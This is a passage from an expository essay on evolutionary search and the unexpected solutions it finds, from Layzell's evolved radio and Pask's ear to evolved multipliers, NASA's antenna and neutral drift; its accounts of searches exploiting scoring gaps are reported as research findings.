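The same circuit would not start if the computer set its switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspected that it needed some initial condition, such as a charge in a particular place, that only the original order produced. That would also explain why reloading got it working again. The tone discriminator was less sensitive to its initial state because its gates returned to the same state during every pulse.

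None of these weaknesses affected the score, because the search tested each circuit for only a few milliseconds and always under much the same conditions.

### Pask's ear and the conditions for a new sensor

Bird and Layzell were interested in how animals acquire new senses. The small bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, descend from jaw bones, which in turn descend from parts of the gills in fish. They argue that selection can produce a new sensor in a machine only under three conditions:

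- The machine operates in the physical world.
- Its basic parts have no fixed functions.
- Those parts respond to many kinds of physical influence.

The motherboard met these conditions because the search could use transistors outside their normal operating range, and because copper tracks respond to radio waves even when they aren't designed to.

They knew of only one earlier device of this kind, an electrochemical "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it drew more current and grew further, while threads that carried no current dissolved. New branches grew in many directions and most disappeared, a form of trial and error without a genotype. Pask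 rewarded useful responses by increasing the current, which let more threads grow.

Vibration, temperature, magnetism and the chemistry of the solution also affect the threads. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) retells the recollection of Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer that one night in 1956 or 1957, the two men hung a microphone out of a window to pick up traffic noise from Baker Street in London. By dawn the threads had begun to respond to sound. Pask later took about half a day to train a dish to distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. He also grew networks that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

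The evidence for the ear is weaker than for the radio. Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication.

The three conditions are drawn from only two cases, and they cannot be sufficient. Ten runs on the same motherboard produced ordinary oscillators, and Thompson's chip arguably met all three conditions without developing a sensor for anything new. The surroundings must also contain a signal that improves the score, like the one the PCs apparently provided for the radio.

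### Computing with gold particles and doped silicon

Later researchers have used similar searches to make unusual materials compute. This is usually called evolution in materio, a term Miller and Downing coined in 2002, according to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017). The experimenters fix where inputs enter the material and where outputs leave it, and treat everything in between as a black box. The search then adjusts other signals, such as voltages, until the outputs are right.

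In *Evolution in Materio*, liquid crystal separated two tones. Kotsialos, Massey and colleagues (2014) trained logic functions in a film of carbon nanotubes scattered at random through a polymer.

*Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic* (2015) reports a better-known case, in which a group at the University of Twente placed gold particles 20 nanometres across between electrodes, separated by insulating molecules. At very low temperatures, each particle acts as a switch that passes single electrons. Nobody designed the arrangement of the particles, and the evolutionary search varied six control voltages. With suitable voltages, the same particles could act as any two-input logic gate, a job that would take about ten transistors in a conventional circuit.

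Phys.org's *Researchers use disordered matter for computation* (2015) reports that the network contained up to 100 particles and that the genetic algorithm almost always found a working gate in fewer than 200 generations, or about an hour. Physics Today's *Clump of gold nanoparticles acts as energy efficient logic gates* adds that another set of voltages made the network add two bits. The main drawback was the operating temperature, about 0.3 degrees above absolute zero.

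The hardest gates to find are XOR, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ, and its opposite, XNOR. In XOR, switching one input from 0 to 1 must raise the output if the other input is 0 and lower it if the other is 1. The current in the material must therefore sometimes fall when a voltage rises, which ordinary resistors cannot make happen.

Chen, van Gelder and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with a disordered dopant-atom network in silicon*, replaced the gold with impurity atoms, called dopants, in silicon. Most early devices of this type ran at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Kareem, Cassola and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*, obtained XOR and XNOR at room temperature from devices with eight electrodes. They did this by skipping an acid-cleaning step, which preserved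 charge-trapping defects at the silicon surface.

Other room-temperature devices have done more practical work. In *In-materia speech recognition* (2024), the devices extract features from raw sound and a second analogue chip classifies the words. Together they are nearly as accurate as software on two standard sets of spoken words. *Directed evolution effectively selects for DNA based physical reservoir computing networks* (2025) proposes evolving DNA networks for computation and tests the idea in simulation.

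Researchers can now set the voltages without random search. *Dopant Network Processing Units* (2020) reports that researchers first ran a genetic algorithm directly on the chip. Later they built a software model of the device and used gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each voltage slightly to improve the result.

Researchers could use these devices before they understood them, because the search needed only measurements of the output. Kareem and colleagues found that, at room temperature, the behaviour of the silicon devices comes from competition between charge injected by the electrodes and the fixed charge of the dopants. For years, researchers had attributed it to electrons hopping between dopant atoms.

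### Could a simulation have produced the radio?

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new sensor in simulation. A programmer has to specify how each influence affects each part and, to keep the computation manageable, leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. This fixes the possible interactions before the search begins. A simulation of ten transistors that leaves out radio waves cannot produce a radio receiver.

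Layzell's simulation of the NOT gate worked when he included a resistor to stand in for the oscilloscope. A simulation can therefore reproduce a circuit's dependence on the equipment measuring it, but Layzell knew to add the resistor only from working with the real circuit.

Simulations can also find useful settings for unusual materials. Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer (2023), in *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality*, obtained logic gates from simulated gold networks. de Wilde (2019), in *Dopant networks for energy-efficient classification*, did the same for doped silicon, using a genetic algorithm and the hopping theory that Kareem and colleagues now question. *Critical nonlinear aspects of hopping transport for reconfigurable logic* (2023) maps which settings of five control voltages produce working gates. But in all this work the researchers chose the inputs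 beforehand, so none of it produced a new sensor.

A simulation might include the general laws of electromagnetism instead of a list of interactions. If it also modelled the board, the room and the PCs in enough detail, it seems that a radio could in principle evolve in it without the programmer ever having thought of one. The laws would fix in advance what was possible, but physical laws do that for a real board too. In practice, simulating a whole laboratory in that much detail for every candidate would take too much computation, and any shortcut would require the programmer to decide what to leave out.

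Bird and colleagues were more cautious in 2003, saying it was undecided whether a purely computational process can create new basic parts. They compared basic parts to letters. In their view, a search in simulation can form new words from existing letters, while the radio and Pask's ear added new letters. They accepted that new words alone can be surprising.

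## Does the same thing happen in software, simulation and engineering design?

Searches that run entirely inside a computer are unlikely to find a new sensor as Layzell's did, but they still produce solutions that nobody expected. The main collection of such cases is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the mailing lists of researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, received 90, and published 32. They sorted the stories into four categories:

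- Misspecified fitness functions, where the score did not measure what the experimenters thought it measured.
- Unintended debugging, where a candidate scored well by exploiting an unknown bug in the software or hardware.
- Exceeded expectations, where the solution was legitimate but the experimenters had not considered it or had thought it impossible.
- Convergence with biology, where the result resembled something in nature that nobody had built into the program.

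### Falling creatures and a landing aircraft

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would use limbs or wriggle like snakes, but the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving. A tall body starts with potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls. Sims had to give each creature time to settle before he began scoring it.

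Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping creatures. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally a tall tower that never moved. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground, since a motionless tower cannot raise its base. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better by falling over instead of jumping. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

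Software tests have similar gaps. GenProg, which "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, was also used in a project that limited processor time. There it produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A related experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

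A clear example of an exploited bug comes from Robert Feldt, who in 1997 tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The controller had to stop the aircraft while putting little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the simulated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

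It can be hard to tell a bad score from a bug. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues list this as a misspecified fitness function, but it could as easily count as a bug in the simulator.

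### Elbow-walking robots and digital parasites

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they used a simulation to build up a large stock of different gaits. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, grouped gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest in each group, instead of a single overall winner. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground all the time. Lehman and colleagues recount that the search found one, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

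Like Krcah's pole, Cully's robot turned over and met the stated conditions in a way its makers had not anticipated. Cully's team was pleased because it wanted as many ways of walking as possible.

In another experiment, Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved small programs that had to follow a trail of food. The programs earned points for covering the trail and lost points for leaving it. They could sense food and turns but not the end of the trail, so nobody expected a program to do better than walking one step too far and losing a few points. In one run, a program got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the right number.

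Some of the biological cases have no fitness function. In 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a world of small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that copy themselves more successfully become more common, which takes the place of a score. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but the first time it ran without crashing, it produced parasites, short programs that had no copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Because they were shorter, they took less time to copy. Other programs then evolved that were immune to the parasites, and others that took over the parasites' processor time.

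A similar system, Avida, produced organisms with double-length genomes, which also occur in nature. An Avida organism normally copies its genome in a loop, one instruction per pass, and checks on each pass whether it has reached the end. In some organisms, a mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so they checked only after every two instructions. If the genome had an odd number of instructions, the organism could miss the end and copy the whole genome again. The researchers discovered this only because reviewers of a paper asked why the populations fell into two groups.

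### Multipliers with fewer gates

It is hard to judge from an anecdote how good a solution was. Engineering papers are more useful because they usually compare the evolved design with a conventional one.

A three-bit multiplier is a circuit that takes two numbers from 0 to 7 and gives their product. Engineers normally base it on long multiplication, using AND gates to multiply pairs of digits and other gates to add the results. The most efficient conventional version has 30 two-input gates. In *The Genetic Algorithm as a Discovery Engine*, Miller, Kalganova and colleagues looked for alternatives with a search that connects gates at random and tests whether the circuit multiplies, without using long multiplication as a guide.

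Despite the paper's title, this search was close to hill climbing. It kept one parent, filled the next generation with mutated copies of it, and chose the best circuit as the new parent. Unlike the simplest hill climber, it could change several parts of the genotype at once. The genotype described a grid of 42 cells, giving each cell's type of gate and the source of its inputs. The team allowed only AND, AND with one input inverted, and XOR. To have a reasonable chance of a correct circuit, a run needed about three million generations. The team made 550 runs, with these results:

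| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Some products wrong | 372 |
| All products right, more than 30 gates | 120 |
| All products right, 30 gates | 29 |
| All products right, 29 gates | 17 |
| All products right, 28 gates | 11 |
| All products right, 27 gates | 1 |

The team noticed that one gate in the 27-gate circuit did nothing and removed it, which left 26. This improvement is smaller than it looks because the conventional design also has 26 gates if it can use multiplexers, which select one of two signals, and each multiplexer counts as one gate.

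Later searches did better. *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits* (Miller, Job and Vassilev, 2000) reports three-bit multipliers with 20 percent fewer gates than the conventional 30, or 24. *Embedding Landscape Neutrality to Build a Bridge from the Conventional* (Vassilev and Miller) reports one with 23, found by starting from the conventional circuit and making changes that kept it correct. *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits* (Vassilev, Job and Miller, 2000) reports that the same approach produced a four-bit multiplier with 57 gates. That is 10.9 percent fewer than the best conventional design, so the conventional one must have 64.

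People only partly understand these circuits. They can easily confirm that a three-bit multiplier works by trying all 64 pairs of inputs, and anybody can trace what each gate does, but explaining why the arrangement is a good one is much harder. In the 26-gate circuit, for example, the lowest digit of the product also helps to produce two of the higher digits, whereas the conventional circuit uses it only as output. Long multiplication has no counterpart to this extra use.

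Miller and colleagues hoped to learn general design principles by comparing evolved circuits of increasing size. With adders, they found a principle that engineers already knew. Their best two-bit adder consisted of two of their best one-bit adders, with the carry passing from one to the other, an arrangement called a ripple-carry adder. The evolved three-bit multiplier had no visible repeating parts, and Vassilev and Miller wrote that nobody had yet worked out reusable modules with the advantages of the evolved designs.

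### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's three Space Technology 5 (ST5) satellites, launched in March 2006, carried a bent-wire antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The genotype was a set of building instructions, such as adding a given length of wire or turning by a given angle. A simulator then calculated how the finished antenna would perform. For the first version, the score was a product of three numbers, and lower was better:

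F = vswr × gain_error × gain_outlier

The first number depends on how much power the antenna reflects instead of transmitting. The second measures how far the signal strength falls short of its target across the required directions, and the third counts the directions in which the signal is below the permitted minimum. The search started from random designs and took about ten hours, according to SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software*.

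The team had limited its search to antennas with four identical arms. Then NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the antenna also had to transmit straight up. A symmetrical four-armed antenna cannot do that, so the team switched to a single arm. It left out branches because branching wires had been difficult to make accurately. It also replaced the third part of the score with a measure of how even the signal was. The team had a prototype of the new antenna within a month.

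A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna made of helical wires. Each satellite needed two antennas. On a mock-up, two of the contractor's antennas were 38 percent efficient, while two evolved ones were 93 percent efficient. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's. These figures all come from the team that evolved the antenna. In an earlier competition entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden had described the first evolved antennas as comparable in performance to the contractor's, although only the evolved ones met the mission's requirements.

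For a second mission, a communications satellite called TDRS-C, the team used hill climbing for much of the work. They first ran an evolutionary algorithm about 150 times, testing up to 50,000 designs in each run. A hill climber then started from the best design of each run and tested up to 100,000 more, and the 23 best results went through another round. Most of the 23 came very close to the specification, and one exceeded it. NASA had asked for two types of antenna element, one to receive and one to both transmit and receive, but this design met the requirements for both.

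How these antennas work in general is well understood, since the simulator applies standard electromagnetic theory and the measurements largely agreed with its predictions. But Linden and colleagues don't explain the individual bends in the ST5 wire. It is debatable whether the antenna counts as unanticipated. Its shape is unusual, but the engineers had chosen to search among bent wires, so they anticipated that class of design.

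### New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States detect them by splitting a laser beam, sending it along two 4-kilometre arms at right angles, and comparing the light that returns. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023). The paper appeared in Physical Review X in 2025.

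A mirror is either in a layout or not, which makes it hard to improve a layout gradually. The physicists got around this with a grid in which every cell contains a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Each part has adjustable properties, including how much light it lets through. A mirror that lets through all the light has the same effect as no mirror, so small adjustments can gradually turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers.

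Their program, Urania, ran 1,000 local optimisations in parallel. Each one used gradient descent, which is more efficient than a hill climber's random changes but still only finds improvements close to the current design. Each optimisation started from a design in a shared pool, usually a good one, and added a little noise to help it escape local optima. If it found something better, the new design replaced the old one. Other processes tried removing parts that made no difference. The whole search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

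The physicists compared the designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, after optimising Voyager's settings for each type of signal. A design therefore needed a better layout, not just better settings, to beat it. They report 50 designs that did, although their breakdown by type of signal adds up to 59. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. It could detect such events from about four times as far away and nearly 70 times as often, because the volume a detector covers grows with the cube of its range.

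As in the anecdotes, the search also found designs that scored well because of gaps in the score. The program calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies across the target range. When the physicists used fewer, they got useless designs that were sensitive only in very narrow bands at the tested frequencies. The main score also left out thermal noise, the tiny random motion of warm mirrors. After simplifying three of the designs, the physicists found that those with very short cavities between light mirrors had far too much thermal noise. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again.

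The physicists came to understand these three designs quite well. All three feed laser light into the arms in an unusual way, and two feed it in from the sides, as do most of the other designs they examined. In the supernova design, light pushes on mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The physicists recognised this as a new version of a known effect called an optical spring. They simplified the neutron-star design to understand it, and the simplified version was only half as sensitive as the original.

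Most of the collection has had no such treatment. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that physicists will need new analysis tools to understand designs like these. The designs have also only been simulated. Adhikari's group lists effects that the score still omits, such as thermal motion in the mirrors' suspensions, on its Caltech Experimental Gravity page *Generative Optical Design*, and acknowledges that including them may change which layouts are best.

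### How often do searches surprise people?

Dozens of well-documented cases leave little doubt that simple searches produce unanticipated solutions. They involve simulated bodies, computer programs, digital circuits and optical instruments, so the effect does not depend on the peculiar physics of Thompson's chip or Layzell's motherboard.

Lehman and colleagues suggest that surprise in digital evolution is common. They may be right, but their collection can't establish it. People volunteered the stories because they were memorable, and the editors chose about a third of them for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody sent in an account of a search that found roughly what everyone expected, and without knowing how many such searches there were, we can't work out a rate of surprise from the 32 published stories.

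The bias also works in the other direction, because researchers tend to treat a surprise as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the final experiment, as Lehman and colleagues point out. Many cases must have gone unreported, and the doubled genomes in Avida nearly did. The true number of surprises is unknown but certainly higher than the published number, and the number of uneventful runs is also unknown.

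The stories are probably more reliable than most anecdotes, since the people who ran the experiments supplied and checked them. Thompson's circuit is an exception, because he is not among the authors and their short account of his work contains the mistakes described earlier. Hindsight also makes it hard to judge how surprising the results were. It seems obvious now that a tall creature will fall over, and there is usually no record of what the researchers expected beforehand.

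Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their searches surprise them, but they had not done so when they published the final version of their paper in 2020. Anyone running such a survey would have to decide whether to count projects or runs, because a project may have only one strange result in a thousand runs.

Among the papers that report every run, the share of runs that produced something unanticipated varies widely. Half of Layzell's 20 runs produced the ordinary oscillators he had asked for. In the multiplier experiments, 29 of the 550 three-bit runs, or about 5 percent, beat the conventional design. Miller and colleagues had also run the same kind of search 1,000 times on the smaller two-bit multiplier. Of those runs, 992 produced a correct circuit, and 139 of these circuits used seven gates, the same number as the conventional design. They report none that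 used fewer.

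## How can a search with no foresight reach such solutions?

About a third of the three-bit multiplier runs produced a working circuit, and the rest ended with circuits that got some products wrong. Connecting gates at random would practically never produce a working multiplier. The successful runs found one because the score rose with every additional correct output bit, so the search could improve a circuit a little at a time without any information about the finished design.

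### Partial credit

Suppose a hill climber has to find a string of 64 bits that are all 1s. It flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score drops. The time it needs depends on how many bits must be right before the score goes up.

| What earns points | Expected number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Each 1 | About 260 |
| Each complete block of 4 | About 900 |
| Each complete block of 8 | About 6,500 |
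| Each complete block of 16 | About 600,000 |
| Each complete block of 32 | About 13 billion |
| Only the complete string | About 2 × 10^19 |

The target and the allowed changes are the same in every row. If only the complete string earns a score, hill climbing does no better than guessing, and a computer testing a billion strings a second would need about 600 years to find the target.

The row for blocks of eight shows the test on which the genetic algorithm did worse than the tolerant hill climber. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest called this kind of test a "Royal Road" because they expected it to give the genetic algorithm an easy path.

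An incomplete block of K bits adds nothing to the score, so the flips within it amount to a random walk among its 2^K possible settings, and reaching the complete one takes about 2^K flips. (For eight bits the exact average is 301, higher than 2^8 = 256 because the search revisits settings it has already tried.) In a string of N blocks, only one flip in N falls in any particular block, so completing that block takes about N · 2^K evaluations.

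At first, however, any of the N blocks could be the next to come right, so the first completion takes only N · 2^K / N evaluations. The next takes N · 2^K / (N − 1), and so on, until a single block is left and takes the full N · 2^K. Completed blocks stay complete, because the climber rejects any flip that breaks one. Adding up the waiting times gives:

T ≈ N · 2^K · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ 2^K · N · (ln N + 0.577)

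For a large number of blocks N, each K bits long, the search time grows roughly as 2^K · N ln N. Going from eight blocks to sixteen multiplies the time by about two and a half, while doubling the length of each block from eight bits to sixteen multiplies it by 256. A long chain of small improvements therefore takes relatively little time, while a single large step that brings no benefit until it is complete can take impossibly long.

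Few practical problems come with a score as smooth as counting 1s, so experimenters often have to design scores that give partial credit, as Thompson did with average voltage and Layzell with amplitude. The credit must also be larger than the measurement error. Thompson advised making each test just accurate enough that noise does not hide the small gains. He did not know whether tests shorter than his own would have worked.

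### Steps that need not make sense

People can design only circuits whose behavior they can predict before building them. A circuit can break the usual rules of digital design and still work, because those rules exist to make the design work manageable for people, as Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) point out in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*.

An evolutionary search makes a mutation and scores the result, so nobody has to work out in advance how the mutation will affect the circuit. A mutation can therefore join parts that a designer would keep separate, and the intermediate circuits don't have to be understandable. Thompson's run gave up a tidy response to one tone. An engineer improving the circuit by hand would probably have kept that response and tried to fix the other tone separately.

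Thompson and colleagues tried the approach on a robot that had to avoid walls. Echo pulses from two sonars went straight into an evolved circuit, which drove the two motors directly. The whole controller was 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops (one-bit storage elements). It also tolerated a fault that fixed any single bit of the memory at 0 or 1. The researchers attribute the controller's efficiency to evolving it as real hardware and letting the search control many of the timing constraints that a designer would normally fix.

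A search without foresight needs many trials. The tone circuit took about 250,000 tests, which a computer can reasonably run unattended over a few weeks but an engineer could not reasonably do by hand. Measurement also shows only how a candidate performs under the test conditions, whereas a designer who understands a circuit can often predict how it will behave under other conditions.

Keeping the designer's rules might have made the search harder as well as narrower. Conventional structures suit people who plan from the top down, but small random changes may not easily improve them. For instance, if every intermediate circuit had to follow a clock, the search would have to reject a change that improved the circuit by departing from the clock's timing, even if later changes could have built on it.

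### Changes that leave the score alone

A search can make progress through neutral changes, which alter the genotype but not the score. Thompson and colleagues give a two-bit example in which a string scores 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A climber that accepts only improvements can never leave 00, but one that also accepts neutral changes can move to 01, and from there a single flip reaches 11.

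A neutral network is a set of genotypes that have equal scores and are connected by neutral changes. A search can drift through such a network for a long time, and different improvements may be within reach at each point. This makes local optima less of an obstacle than the image of climbing a hill suggests. A real hill offers only a few directions to try, whereas an 1,800-bit genotype has 1,800 neighbours one flip away and about 1.6 million two flips away. A climber that accepts ties has to stop only if every neighbour within its reach is worse.

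In *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way* (1996), Harvey and Thompson found that the population in the tone-circuit run was genetically very similar throughout its progress, yet travelled a long way through the space of genotypes. This differs from the usual account of genetic algorithms, in which a random population samples the whole search space, crossover gradually concentrates it on the best regions, and the search is more or less over once the strings are alike.

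Harvey had developed a theory for searches of this kind, in which the population behaves like a single species, and called the process "hill crawling" in *Evolutionary Robotics and SAGA* (1992). With very little mutation, such a population climbs to the nearest local optimum and stays there, while too much mutation makes it lose its gains and turns the search random. At a moderate mutation rate, some members spread out along ridges of nearly equal score and may reach the foot of a higher hill.

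The highest safe mutation rate follows from an argument that biologists first made about molecules. If each of a string's l bits flips with probability m, a copy has no mutations with probability about e^(−ml). Suppose the best string leaves σ times as many offspring as the average. Its numbers won't fall as long as σ · e^(−ml) is at least 1, so the average number of mutations per string, ml, should not exceed ln σ. For σ between 2 and 20, this limit is between about 0.7 and 3. Thompson and colleagues recommend between 1 and 5 mutations per string, partly because mutations in bits that have no effect do no harm.

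Thompson's mutation rate was 2.7 per string. His best string had about twice the typical number of offspring, which gives a limit of 0.7. By this argument, 2.7 was safe if roughly three quarters of the bits didn't matter. That is plausible, since 68 of the 100 cells in the final circuit could be held constant. The program also copied the best string unchanged into every generation, so mutation could not destroy it.

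At this rate, about 94 percent of strings have five or fewer of their 1,800 bits mutated, and crossover between such similar strings adds little. So it is reasonable to call the tone-circuit run a local search, although the program kept 50 strings and could occasionally make a bigger jump.

Harvey and Thompson suggested that neutral networks may have been crucial. A single run cannot establish this, since there was no matching run without neutral changes. The mutations that first made the circuit respond to frequency also complicate the suggestion, because they would have been neutral in a logic simulation but were not on the real chip.

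### Does drifting help?

Miller and Thomson, in *Cartesian Genetic Programming*, made the missing comparison on a different problem. A program had to steer an imaginary ant along a winding, broken trail on a 32 by 32 grid so that it ate all 89 pieces of food within 600 time steps. The ant could sense only whether the square in front of it held food. The search kept a single parent, as in the multiplier experiments. One version let an equally good copy replace the parent, while the other, otherwise identical, required a strict improvement.

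They made 100 runs of each version at twelve mutation rates. The table shows how many runs solved the problem at four of the rates.

| Genes mutated | Ties accepted | Strict improvement only |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34 | 17 |
| 14% | 93 | 39 |
| 25% | 93 | 52 |
| 40% | 63 | 40 |

Accepting ties gave more successes at all twelve mutation rates. With each version at its best rate, accepting ties gave 93 successes and the strict version 52, a difference much too large to be luck. The strict version did best with heavier mutation, presumably because it could leave a plateau only by jumping straight to something better.

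Vassilev and Miller made the same kind of comparison on the three-bit multiplier. Miller's 2014 tutorial slides, *Cartesian Genetic Programming*, which have the same title as the earlier paper, describe 100 runs of 10 million generations with neutral mutations allowed, compared with runs with them disabled. *Evolving graphs with semantic neutral drift* (Atkinson, Plump and Stepney, 2019) reports that allowing neutral mutations significantly raised the success rate.

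The encoding in these experiments allows a lot of drift because the genotype lists more gates or instructions than the finished design uses, and mutations in the unconnected ones don't affect the score. Miller counts 362,880 possible genotypes for a simple case with nine nodes in a row, each taking its one input from anywhere earlier in the row. Only one genotype uses all nine nodes, and the average genotype uses fewer than three. In tests on a two-bit multiplier, search worked best when about 95 percent of the genes were inactive.

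Miller and Thomson point out that a neutral change, such as a mutation in a spare gene, is useful only if it affects what later changes can do. For example, an unconnected gate may mutate several times with no effect and then improve the circuit when another mutation connects it.

Drift took the search from the conventional multiplier circuit to the 23-gate one, which uses fewer gates. Vassilev and Miller call this route a "neutral bridge" because the search crossed it without passing through a broken circuit.

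Researchers still disagree about how generally neutral changes help. Atkinson and colleagues cite a dispute over problems where the score gives almost no guidance. Yu and Miller claimed that neutral changes helped on these problems, and Collins replied that random search did better. Both the successes and Collins's objection make sense if neutral changes bring new candidates within reach but don't guide the search toward a solution. The search would then still need a nearby candidate with a better score.

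Atkinson and colleagues also tested neutral changes that they had designed. Their program rewrote working parts of a circuit using laws of logic, for example replacing NOT (A AND B) with (NOT A) OR (NOT B). The new circuit computes the same thing, so its score cannot change, but its neighbours are different. This improved performance on most of their test problems, and their analysis indicated that the benefit did not come simply from the circuits getting bigger.

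### Why the simpler method can win

The Royal Road climber also benefited from neutral changes. But a genetic algorithm can accept ties too, so this doesn't explain why the genetic algorithm took about ten times as many evaluations as the climber.

In principle, the genetic algorithm should have taken far fewer evaluations. A flip can complete only one block, whereas a new random string gives all eight a chance to be completed at once. Mitchell and Forrest's idealised genetic algorithm draws random strings, saves any completed block, and combines the saved blocks by crossover. It would need about 700 evaluations in this test.

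This figure holds only if the population keeps making independent attempts at every block. Hitchhiking prevented this in the real population. The strings came to have the same faults in the same places, so crossover could do little to remove them. Convergence did less harm in Thompson's run because mutation was frequent enough for the search to keep progressing without relying on crossover.

The ant trail is a less artificial comparison. Miller and Thomson list published estimates of how many evaluations each method needs for a 99 percent chance of success. Koza's genetic programming, which evolves large populations of programs mainly by crossover, needed 450,000. Strict hill climbing needed 186,000. Miller and Thomson's search, which accepts ties, needed 173,000 at its best mutation rate, an estimate based on 32 of 100 runs succeeding within 1,440 generations.

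These numbers don't support a firm ranking. Miller and Thomson warn that such estimates can vary widely when they depend on a few successful runs, and they cite earlier work in which genetic programming and other methods did not do much better than random search on this trail. The comparisons do show that a simple search can find something its designers would struggle to find themselves.

### When the score leads the wrong way

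A graded score can still lead a search away from the best solution. Suppose a block of eight bits earns 8 points if it is all 1s, and otherwise earns 7 minus the number of 1s. The best setting is 11111111, but nearly every improvement leads towards 00000000, which earns 7. From there any single flip lowers the score, so the climber is stuck. Researchers call a score like this deceptive.

The climber has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching the top, because it must either start there or start with seven 1s and flip the remaining 0 first. Even if it restarted the moment it got stuck, it would need about 2,000 evaluations on average, compared with 256 for random guessing. A misleading score can be worse than one that gives almost no guidance, since the same climber needs only about 300 evaluations on a Royal Road block, where an incomplete setting scores nothing.

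Neutral changes don't help here, because there are no equally good candidates to drift through. The usual remedies, such as restarts, larger mutations and occasionally accepting a worse candidate, all make climbing less efficient. If each bit of the block flips with a probability of one in eight, for example, the search would get from all 0s to all 1s in a single step about once in 17 million attempts.

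A very small error in the score can stop a search, as happened when Thompson's uncalibrated fitness function slightly favoured circuits that copied the input. Once the error was corrected, the search still produced such circuits at first, but then improved them.

Many of the failures in the published experiments may have a similar cause, though we can rarely be sure. A multiplier run that ended with wrong products could have been at a true local optimum, or it could have been drifting on a plateau that it would have left with more time. Anyone who had stopped Layzell's search for a NOT gate at generation 1,900, shortly before it succeeded, would have concluded that it was stuck.

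### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method is better than any other on average over all possible fitness functions. The theorem applies when the search space and the set of possible scores are both finite. It gives equal weight to every way of assigning scores to candidates, and it doesn't count repeat tests of the same candidate. Under these conditions, any two methods have the same overall chance of producing any given sequence of scores in their first m tests. Hill climbing therefore does exactly as well on average as random guessing or a method that always prefers the worse candidate.

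A case with three candidates, A, B and C, shows why. If each can score 0 or 1, there are eight possible fitness functions. A method that tests A first finds a 1 immediately in four of them. In the other four, B and C have every combination of scores, so whichever the method tests next scores 1 in two of the four. No rule for choosing between B and C can improve on this, because A's score gives no information about either.

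The theorem averages over every possible function, and in nearly all of these the scores of neighbouring candidates are unrelated. It therefore doesn't imply that no method can be generally useful, or that a successful hill climber must have had the answer built in, as people sometimes conclude. For example, suppose each 64-bit string is scored by its count of 1s, and those scores are then reassigned among the strings at random. Flipping a bit no longer changes the score by one point. A hill climber could find the highest-scoring string in about 260 evaluations before the change, but finding it now requires testing half of all the strings on average.

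The problems in this field are not random draws from that enormous set. Changing one bit on Thompson's chip usually altered only one connection or gate, so neighbouring genotypes often behaved alike and the score of one helped predict the score of the next. Nobody designed the chip to make evolution easy, but Thompson chose the score after his earlier attempts with a threshold score had failed.

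## How much does the size of the search space matter?

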